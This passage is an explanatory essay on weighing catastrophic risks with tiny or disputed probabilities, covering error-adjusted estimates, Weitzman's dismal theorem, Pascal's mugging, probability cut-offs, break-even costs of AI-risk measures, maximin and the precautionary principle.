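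P(X|not A) is therefore best understood as the probability someone would give the disaster after discarding the safety argument but keeping everything else they know. This is still a judgement, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) fairly points out that people managing risks often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, and can't always delay a decision. However high the estimate, the second term can add at most P(not A) to the total.

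Another worry is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion figure still rises to about 1 in 10 million.

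### When to stop reading the zeros

All this suggests comparing a very small published probability with the product of two estimates, the chance that the argument behind it is seriously wrong and the chance of the event if it is. If the published figure is well above the product, it can be used as it stands. If it is below, it should be read as "no more than about the product", because the method can't show anything smaller. For the chance of a serious flaw, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable start if outsiders have checked the argument, and 1 in 100 if they haven't. Only further arguments that could fail separately justify a much lower estimate.

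Fouchier's estimate of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years does badly on this test. If a reader is 99% sure that his reasoning is right, and would accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year if it were wrong, the 1% chance of error must be multiplied by that range. The reader's estimate of the risk therefore can't be lower than between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year.

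Some tiny probabilities need no adjustment for possible errors in the calculation. A ticket in a fair lottery with 100 million tickets has a 1-in-100-million chance of winning. There may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone has rigged the draw, but a ticket held by someone unconnected to the rigging is no more likely to win a rigged draw than a fair one, so this possibility is no reason to raise the estimate.

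Whether the product is low enough depends on the decision. Kent argued that a risk to everyone alive isn't negligible unless it is far below 1.6 in 10 billion, the level at which the expected number of deaths was one. If a single argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, it can bring the estimated risk down to that level only if the disaster would have less than about a 1-in-6-million chance without the argument.

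Several signs suggest that a figure claims more than its method can support:

- It is smaller than any plausible error rate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. Four independent arguments, each with only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, would get to 10⁻²⁴.
- Nobody can find the calculation. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that scientists had put the chance of the first atomic bombs destroying the world at slightly under three in a million. The technical study contained no such number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.
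- A ceiling has become a promise, as in "safe for 500 million years".
- The argument is long and has no separate check. The one from exploding stars takes about 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each adds up to 0.3%.
- The reassuring version outlives its correction. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still sending readers to the original review.
- Everyone who checked the figure wants the project to go ahead. Ord and colleagues recommend a second team whose job is to argue that the danger is real. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment, and an acceptable level of risk agreed before anyone calculates the actual one.

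## Weighing huge losses with tiny or poorly known probabilities

After correcting a probability for possible errors in the calculation, an official still has to multiply it by the harm to get the expected loss. For most hazards, expected loss is a reasonable guide. It can be a poor one when the worst outcomes are vastly worse than the typical one, because an event that almost never happens may then account for nearly all of the expected loss.

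### An average that depends on where the sum stops

Suppose a hazard kills at least one person whenever it strikes, and the chance that it kills more than x people is

1/√x.

Half of these events would kill four people or fewer, one in ten would kill more than 100, and one in a thousand would kill more than a million. To find the average, an analyst has to decide how large a death toll to allow. If no event can kill more than M people, the average is

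2√M − 1.

A cap of 1,000 deaths gives an average of about 62, and a cap of a million gives about 2,000. A cap of eight billion, roughly everyone alive, gives about 179,000. With no cap, the average is infinite.

This hazard has what economists call a fat tail, which means that the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve. Extreme outcomes can then dominate the average and make it depend on the cap, as they do here. Not every fat tail has this effect. If the chance of more than x deaths were 1/x² instead of 1/√x, the tail would still be fat, but the average would be just under 2 whether the cap was 1,000 or a million.

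Physical knowledge sometimes limits how large a loss can be. In the formula for small asteroid impacts, the number of impacts falls with energy to the power 0.9. With any power of 1 or less, the average energy would be infinite if asteroids could be any size. Their size is limited, however, and astronomers have found nearly all of the largest ones near the Earth.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that losses from climate change might have a fat tail and no obvious cap. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, began with climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the UN's climate panel thought it was probably between 2°C and 4.5°C. The 22 studies behind that judgement gave, on average, a 5% chance of more than 7°C. After allowing for the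 carbon that thawing soils and warming seabeds might release, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over the next two centuries or so, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

His theorem describes the consequences of such ignorance. Suppose scientists believe that outcomes follow a bell curve and they know its spread. An outcome six standard deviations worse than average then has a probability of about 1 in a billion. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the true spread is twice as large. In that case, the same outcome is only three standard deviations out, where the probability is 0.135%. Multiplying that by 1% gives about 1 in 74,000, more than 10,000 times the original figure.

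Scientists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of studies, so they should average over every spread the data allow, including some very large ones. The resulting distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's, because past data provide the least information about extreme events.

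The argument also depends on how much a loss matters. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a common version of this assumption, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, and cutting it to a tenth makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

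Weitzman compared how fast the probability of disasters falls with how fast their harm grows as they get worse. Suppose the chance of k successive tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/k⁴. Going from five such falls to six cuts the probability by about half but makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable. Because the value rises faster than the probability falls, the sum of probability times value has no finite limit. If the probabilities followed a bell curve of known spread, they would eventually shrink faster than the value rose, and the sum would be finite.

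Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost all their consumption to guarantee their descendants slightly more. Weitzman did not recommend this. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. Economists put the value of preventing one death at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. The value per person of preventing the end of civilisation is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

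The answer depends heavily on that unknown value. Weitzman considered a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times yearly consumption, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

### What it takes to make the loss infinite

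William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, thought the dismal theorem needed very strong assumptions. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses a building code to illustrate the problem. Suppose planners consider every earthquake likely to happen at least once a century and decide that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. The dismal theorem describes a case in which the safe distance rises from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 and never settles.

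Anyone who receives a cost-benefit study of a catastrophe can use the same check by asking the analysts to include more extreme events and seeing whether their recommendation changes.

Nordhaus objected most strongly to Weitzman's assumption that a dollar's value grows without limit. On that assumption, governments should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

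For evidence of how fat the tail is, he also measured how often output per person collapsed over a decade, using records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The frequency of collapses fell fast enough with their size that the expected loss would be infinite only if people were extremely averse to risk. Their risk aversion would have to be at least 4 on the standard scale, where 2 means that halving consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable.

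This evidence is weaker than it looks. The required risk aversion of 4 is based on a tail that shrinks with a power of about 3. For the worst collapses, in which output fell by more than 70%, Nordhaus himself estimated a power of about 2.4. That would lower the required risk aversion to about 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists commonly estimate. Each of these countries also collapsed while most of the world could still trade with it or send aid, which wouldn't be true in a global disaster.

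In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but denied that this settled climate policy. He compared two probability curves for future warming. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the thin-tailed curve gives a 0.7% chance of at least 10°C, and the fat-tailed one gives 4%. He deliberately assumed severe damage, with 10°C of warming destroying 91% of consumption. He also assumed that beyond some temperature things can't get worse, so the value of an extra dollar stops rising.

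His formulas give the following average values for an extra dollar, compared with its value in a world without warming:

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the damage stops growing at 6°C, the thin tail justifies more spending on prevention than the fat one, because the thin tail makes warming of 2°C or 3°C more likely. So a fat tail doesn't always justify stronger action. But the table also supports Weitzman's argument, because the fat-tail figure triples between the first row and the third, and nobody knows which row is right.

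Pindyck also raised a practical objection. If a society would pay 10% of its income to avert a climate catastrophe, it might pay as much to avert a deadly virus or nuclear terrorism. With twelve such dangers, it would have to pay 120% of its income, so people can't decide what to spend on one catastrophe without considering the others. He still thought that a near-existential threat with a significant probability was worth acting on, and that this conclusion didn't require a theory of tails.

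### What is left when the infinity has gone

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms and found most of them less damaging than they seemed. Some economists had pointed out that an infinite value for the first extra dollar sent to the future only means that people should send more than one. Once they have sent a reasonable amount, the value of another dollar becomes finite. Millner replied that this argument holds only if people can guarantee that the money arrives. Cutting emissions makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum income.

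Other critics had argued that physics limits how hot the planet can get by any given date, because the oceans warm slowly. Millner thought they were probably right about temperature. But the economy could collapse completely at some finite temperature. The usual formulas exclude this possibility, because consumption in them stays above zero even when the average temperature is high enough to boil blood.

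Millner accepted only the criticism about value. The infinite result disappears if economists stop assuming that a dollar's value grows without limit, and few individuals behave as though it does. Economists then have to say how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole, which Millner considered the real question. Adding up people's preferences may not answer it, because he showed that the total can be infinitely bad even when every individual's loss is finite. This can happen because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum, however few they are.

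Weitzman (2009) had replied to an early version of Nordhaus's critique within weeks of the theorem's publication, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that capping the damage or cutting off the tail would remove the infinity, but the answer would then depend on a cap or cut-off that nobody had good grounds for choosing. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extremes and tell politicians when the answers disagreed. He also doubted that people could wait and correct their course later, since about a fifth of any carbon dioxide they release stays in the air after 1,000 years.

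The choice of probability curve can greatly change a risk estimate, even when no infinite quantities are involved. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for climate sensitivity. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of 10°C or more is 1.4% under the fat-tailed curve and 7 in 10 million under the thin-tailed one, a 20,000-fold difference.

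The other example was the damage formula in Nordhaus's well-known climate model, which implied that 10°C of warming would cost only 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. An analyst who uses that formula will find extreme warming unimportant however likely it is. Nordhaus had designed the formula for small temperature changes, as Weitzman acknowledged.

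Weitzman's critics have the stronger argument about the theorem itself. Its infinite result came from a convenient formula for the value of money, and no government should base a budget on it. But Weitzman is more convincing on how to present a cost-benefit study, because a single confident figure for the cost of climate change hides a choice about how to treat unlikely, extreme outcomes.

Some of the dispute was over questions that evidence can settle. Nordhaus argued that Weitzman gave too much weight to weak studies with wide ranges when he combined the 22 studies, and that ice-core records limit climate sensitivity to at most about 12°C. By 2021 the UN panel had narrowed its estimate and thought climate sensitivity was very likely between 2°C and 5°C. That range makes Weitzman's figures for 10°C and 20°C look much too high, but it doesn't affect his mathematics.

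### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before economists did. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God. He reasoned that if God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and if not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. Even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so belief is the better bet.

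One standard reply to Pascal's wager is that a different god might reward honest doubters and punish people who believed for the sake of a reward. That possibility also has some tiny probability and an infinite payoff, so we can't decide which god to bet on by calculating expected value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky showed in 2007 that the problem doesn't require infinite stakes. In a thought experiment he called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. In a 2009 version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more the next day. If Pascal thinks there is only a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger can promise ten quadrillion times what the wallet holds, and the expected value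 then favours handing it over.

The mugger wins because he can enlarge his promise just by talking, while Pascal's doubts don't grow to match. As in Weitzman's theorem, the result depends on how fast the probability shrinks as the stakes grow. Pascal could answer that the chance of a promise being true should shrink at least as fast as the promise grows. A stranger who offers to repay ten dollars is more believable than one who offers ten trillion. That is sensible, but nobody has shown that a reasonable person's doubts must always grow that fast.

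### Ignoring anything below a cut-off

A simpler defence is to treat probabilities below some very small cut-off as zero. The mugger then gets nothing, because the probability that he will keep his promise is below the cut-off, however much he promises. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces the idea to the eighteenth-century French scholars d'Alembert and Buffon, and lists the philosopher Bradley Monton among its recent supporters.

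Supporters of ignoring very small probabilities disagree enormously about where the cut-off should be. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men don't worry about. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

The answer also depends on the period an official considers. An asteroid more than 140 metres wide hits the Earth about once every 11,000 years. Under Buffon's cut-off, an official who plans one year at a time would ignore the danger, but one who plans for a decade would have to take it seriously, because the chance rises to about 1 in 1,100.

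A risk can evade any cut-off if it is split into small enough pieces. Suppose a government ignores risks below 1 in 100,000, and laboratories propose 10,000 experiments that each have an independent 1-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic. Every experiment passes when considered alone, but together they carry about a 1% chance of a pandemic. If the government treated each risk as zero, it would allow each experiment in exchange for a penny, and so would accept that 1% chance for a total of $100.

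An analyst can also bring a single risk below the government's cut-off by dividing it into smaller ones. For example, a 1% chance of a pandemic in the next decade can be described as about 3,650 separate chances of one starting on a particular day, each around 1 in 365,000.

The obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to the total risk from a whole programme. Someone must then decide whether the programme includes other countries' laboratories or next year's experiments, and that decision may determine whether the risk counts at all. Weitzman disliked cut-offs for a different reason. He thought economists who dropped the tail of a climate estimate were in effect arguing that a small and imprecise probability should be "set precisely to 0".

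### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Rejecting probability cut-offs also causes problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, which seems a good trade. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Each trade seems as good as the last, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10 to the power of 50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

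Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unpleasant features. Under a reckless theory, every trade in the series is worth making, even though the result is giving up a sure thing for almost no chance of an enormous gain. Under a timid theory, one of the trades isn't worth making, which means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under any other theory, every trade is an improvement but the final ticket isn't better than the first. That seems as inconsistent as saying that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, but Ann isn't taller than Cal.

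Pindyck's limit on how bad things can get is timid in this sense. An official who treats all disasters that kill more than a billion people as equally bad would pay nothing to reduce a death toll from eight billion to two billion. A probability cut-off is also timid, because a slight fall in probability can push an outcome below it, and no gain, however large, then makes up for the fall.

Timidity is sometimes reasonable. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paradox, writes that it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but reckless to borrow from a loan shark to pay for a party in the hope of winning the lottery. Expected value handles both cases well and runs into trouble only when the prize can grow without limit.

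Some philosophers accept the reckless answer, which they call fanaticism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for it describes a choice between a charity certain to do a modest amount of good and a project that is probably physically impossible but would do enormous good if it worked. A fanatic chooses the project if its expected value is higher. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) admits that this seems wrong but argues that the alternatives are worse.

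One of his arguments is about people who put a limit on the total value the universe can have. The closer the universe already is to that limit, the less an extra happy life adds. So before choosing between the charities, these people would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though neither charity can affect those lives. They might even know that they would choose the risky charity whatever archaeologists discovered, yet choose the safe one until the archaeologists reported.

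Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind the arguments of Wilkinson and of Beckstead and Thomas are inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principles do support it, but anyone who relies on them has to explain why only the narrower versions are true.

Nobody has solved this paradox, but officials rarely need a solution, because it concerns probabilities like one in 10²¹. No risk assessment can support a figure that small, since the chance of a mistake in the assessment is far larger. Officials can refuse to act on such figures without claiming that tiny probabilities deserve no weight, because nobody can tell one in 10²¹ from one in 10⁴⁰, or say whether acting would make the disaster more or less likely.

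### Are warnings about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Critics often accuse people who warn of extinction by AI of Pascal's mugging, which means using an enormous loss to make up for a negligible probability. Some arguments about extinction do have this form. If the future could hold 10⁴⁰ lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ would save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. This reasoning could justify almost any expense, and every objection to Pascal's mugging applies to it.

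But the probabilities in the public argument about AI are much larger. Hubinger's estimate was over 10%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's cut-off. With eight billion people alive today, it implies about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2009 that the size of the prize was never the flaw in Pascal's wager.

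The size of the loss doesn't settle the question by itself either, because the argument still depends on the probability, as it would for an ordinary hazard. The college graduates who answered in the "1 in X" format put extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million. If they were right, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be about 270 by 2100, and AI extinction would be a minor concern beside road accidents.

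The charge is stronger when applied to one person's work. Suppose a researcher's whole career reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. The researcher will almost certainly never know whether the work mattered. But 10,000 such researchers would together reduce the risk by a percentage point. Ignoring each contribution because it is small would be the same mistake as approving 10,000 dangerous experiments one at a time. It matters more whether the one-in-a-million figure has any basis, because if one researcher's work has no effect, 10,000 researchers doing similar work won't reduce the risk either.

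Whether a probability is tiny and whether it is well supported are separate matters:

| Claim | Probability | Support | Objection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid over 140 metres wide will hit this year | 9 in 100,000 | Telescope counts and simulations | The risk may be too small to justify the cost |
| The mugger will keep his promise | Under 1 in a quadrillion | None | The chance is negligible and nothing supports it |
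| AI will kill everyone within ten years | Over 10% | One person's judgement | The true figure could be far lower, or higher |

Two people can agree on every fact about an asteroid and still disagree about whether it is too unlikely to worry about, because they differ on how much to spend to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. More astronomy won't resolve that disagreement. It is the subject of theories about whether to ignore probabilities below some cut-off or cap how much a loss can count.

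Puzzles about tiny probabilities don't help in judging Hubinger's 10%, because any sensible theory of decisions, timid or reckless, treats a real one-in-ten chance of everyone dying as an emergency. A critic therefore has to argue that the figure is wrong or poorly supported, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. No evidence would resolve the paradox of the devil's tickets, but new evidence about whether people can control advanced AI could raise or lower Hubinger's figure a great deal.

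Sceptics sometimes turn a poorly supported estimate into a tiny one without noticing. Suppose some experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that they have understood the danger correctly and otherwise no danger. The sceptic's estimate should then be 0.5%, which is far too high to count as Pascal's mugging. To get down to 1 in 10 million, the sceptic would have to be 99.9999% sure that the experts are wrong. That much confidence about an unprecedented technology needs at least as much support as the 10% estimate does.

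People who give warnings can make the opposite switch. A campaigner may start with a 10% chance of extinction and, when asked for evidence, reply that even a one-in-a-billion chance would be too high. That is a different claim, because a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths among people now alive. To defend it, the campaigner must count vast numbers of future people and answer the objections philosophers have raised in discussing Pascal's mugging. Otherwise, the campaigner must go back and defend the 10%.

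## Choosing a policy when estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Officials often have to decide on a protective measure while experts' estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. They can sometimes decide without settling who is right, by using the measure's price to work out how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the measure to be worth buying. Then they only need to know whether the real probability is above or below that figure.

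### The break-even probability

The probability at which a measure just pays for itself is

p* = C / (rL),

where C is the measure's cost, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. At a round $12 million per life, the loss would be about $9,800 trillion, and a tenth of that is $980 trillion. If the measure costs $10 billion, it breaks even at

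$10 billion / $980 trillion ≈ 1 in 100,000.

If it costs $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year, it breaks even at about 1%.

One of the lowest recent forecasts for a disaster of this size is 0.08% by 2030, from LEAP's experts on the assumption of slow AI progress. One of the higher ones is 6% by 2050, from the AI models. Even the low figure is 80 times the break-even probability for the $10 billion measure, so people who hold either view should fund it, and they don't need to resolve their disagreement first. To reject it, a sceptic has to argue that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 or that the measure won't work.

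At a cost of $10 trillion, the choice depends on which estimate one accepts, because 0.08% is far below the break-even point and 6% is well above it. It also depends on how long the protection lasts. The AI models' estimate of the risk by 2030 is only 0.47%, so even someone who trusted them completely should refuse to pay $10 trillion for protection that ended in 2030.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it matters whether policymakers believe in a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk, because the expected cost of even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, on very little evidence. This is a good reason to hesitate over the $10 trillion measure, but a much weaker reason to hesitate over the $10 billion one, which would be worth its cost at either estimate.

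American regulators already use break-even analysis when they can't put a value on an important benefit. Sunstein (2014), who had led the White House's review of regulations for three years, examined the practice in *The Limits of Quantification*. One of his examples is a rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. Its measurable benefits fell about $200 million short of its costs. The Department of Transportation approved it anyway, partly because the victims of reversing accidents are often small children and the driver is sometimes the child's parent. The department did not carry out a formal break-even analysis, in which it would have judged whether sparing parents the anguish of hitting their own child, along with the other unmeasured benefits, was worth $200 million.

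Sunstein thinks the method works best when officials can at least set a lower or upper limit on the benefit. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are worth at least that much, officials don't need a more exact figure. Without such a limit, they can still use the calculation to see what they would have to find out.

### What the sum leaves out

The share of a risk that a measure removes can be as uncertain as the risk itself. Sunstein (2014) notes that regulators who worry about climate change, financial meltdowns or terrorism may know neither the probability of a catastrophe nor how much a particular rule would reduce it.

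The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this input explicit in his model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even without counting future generations.

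Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for these inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If he keeps his other main assumptions and lowers the risk to 0.1%, the best amount is also zero.

This result differs from the earlier one, in which a $10 billion measure was worth buying even if the probability of disaster was 1 in 100,000, because that example assumed a far more effective measure than Jones would expect. Applied to the whole world, his main assumptions imply that $10 billion would remove about 0.003% of the risk, not 10%. A measure that weak would break even at a disaster probability of about 3%. Anyone who proposes a cheap safeguard therefore has to defend its claimed effect as carefully as the probability of the disaster.

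The cost of a restriction also includes what people lose by going without the technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because AI's benefits are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion to enforce and delays new medicines by a year, and a million people die because of the delay. At $12 million a life, those deaths add $12 trillion to the cost, and the break-even probability rises from 0.001% to 1.2%.

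Economists who weigh AI's benefits against extinction get very different answers. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, it would be worth developing only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. Jones found in earlier work that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also help them live longer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains that in his model, faster growth alone rarely justifies such risks unless people still value extra income highly as they get richer. A forecast of medical progress may therefore matter more to the decision than a forecast of economic growth.

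A protective measure can also create new dangers. If it adds a probability q of another disaster just as large, the break-even probability rises by q/r. Suppose a ban on advanced AI adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster, in the form of a war between countries that want to enforce the ban and countries that don't. If r is a tenth, the ban can't break even when the probability of the original catastrophe is below 0.1%, even if the ban costs nothing. Slowing a technology might also prolong a dangerous period by delaying inventions that would make people safer.

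The value put on a life makes a fairly small difference, at least within one country. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. Agencies base these values on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people pay $90 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, a life counts as $9 million. The US consumer safety agency decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice as much as adults' and dropped the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. These differences change the break-even probability by a factor of two at most.

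Applying an American value of life to everyone on Earth makes a bigger difference. At the 1% break-even point, the $10 trillion measure amounts to charging each person about $1,200 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in their chance of being killed. Many Americans would pay that, but billions of people couldn't. If each life were valued at $1.2 million instead, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 10,000 for the cheap measure and 10% for the expensive one. Every forecast mentioned here would still justify the cheap measure, but a 6% risk would no longer justify the expensive one.

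### Judging a policy by the worst probability in a range

People who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on a range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for this situation in 1989. For each policy, officials calculate the worst expected result that any probability in the range would give. They then choose the policy for which this result is least bad.

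The rule fits a common preference for known odds. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on one with an unknown bias, although they have no reason to think heads is more likely than tails on the second coin. *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2014) argues that reasonable people can disagree about whether this preference is a mistake.

Suppose a government thinks the probability of the AI catastrophe is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. Doing nothing and buying the $10 trillion measure both look worst at 10%. At that probability, doing nothing has an expected loss of $984 trillion, while the measure's price plus the remaining expected loss comes to $896 trillion. The government buys the measure because its worst case is less bad.

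Only the highest estimate in the range affected that choice. The government would have paid up to $98 trillion, most of a year's world output, and adding a 20% estimate to the range would double the limit. So the rule gives enormous influence to whoever supplies the highest estimate, and officials have to decide which estimates are credible enough to include.

The rule doesn't always favour more protection, because it also applies the worst probability to a protective measure's uncertain side effects. Heal and Millner report that in climate models a dislike of unknown odds can raise or lower the best level of emission cuts. They also describe a less extreme approach, in which officials give more weight to the more plausible probabilities in the range. But people who couldn't agree on a probability may not agree on the weights either.

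### Choosing the least bad worst case

A rule called maximin ignores probabilities altogether. Officials look at the worst thing that could happen under each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Suppose a government has these options, with results scored against the world as it is today:

| Policy | If advanced AI is dangerous | If advanced AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
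| Allow it freely | −1,000 | +100 |
| License it | −40 | +60 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the ban because the ban's worst possible result is 0. It would still select the ban if the worst result of licensing were −1 and the best were +1,000.

The economist John Harsanyi criticized the maximin rule in 1975, after the philosopher John Rawls had used it in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

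Some economists concluded that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that they overlook the cases the rule is meant for, in which nobody can assign any probability. The traveller in Harsanyi's example could look up how often planes crash. Without that information, choosing the safer option wouldn't show an infinite fear of risk.

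That defence covers few real decisions. Sunstein himself calls complete ignorance "pretty rare", because regulators can often say, for instance, that a risk is between 1% and 5%. Like Pindyck, he worries about competing dangers. A country that spent everything on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for a lesser disaster that was 90% likely. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he judged that the rule would generally reduce people's well-being.

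Sunstein still thinks it reasonable to follow maximin when one policy's worst case is far worse than another's and the safer policy gives up little. Officials can often compare how bad the outcomes are without knowing how likely they are. In the table, free access risks −1,000 and gains only 40 points over licensing if all goes well, so few people would object to rejecting it. The choice between a licence and a ban is harder, and maximin selects the ban without counting the 60 points that the ban gives up.

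Another rule, minimax regret, takes missed benefits into account. The regret from a policy is the gap between its result and the best result any option could have achieved in the same circumstances. Officials choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If AI is safe, a ban gives up the 100 points that free access would have brought. Licensing falls 40 points short of the best result whether AI is safe or dangerous, so officials following this rule would choose licensing.

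But adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme of defences that would score +80 if AI is dangerous and −500 if it is safe. The programme's maximum regret is 600, so it won't be chosen, but it raises the best possible result in the dangerous case to 80. Licensing could now fall 120 points short of the best result and the ban at most 100, so the ban becomes the choice under the rule.

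### Precaution against what?

Governments are more likely to invoke the precautionary principle than maximin, but they mean different things by it. In the strongest version, whoever creates a possible risk has the burden of proof, and governments should regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) rejects this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The UN climate convention contains a milder one, which calls for precautions to be cost-effective. A cost-effective precaution reaches its goal as cheaply as possible, which, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out, is different from passing a cost-benefit test. Cost-effectiveness doesn't tell officials how ambitious the goal should be.

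Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, made in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. He discusses a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might have led to more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle seemed to require a stricter one. But a stricter limit raises the price of treated water, and some households might respond by drilling private wells, which can contain more arsenic. The principle would then count against the stricter limit as well.

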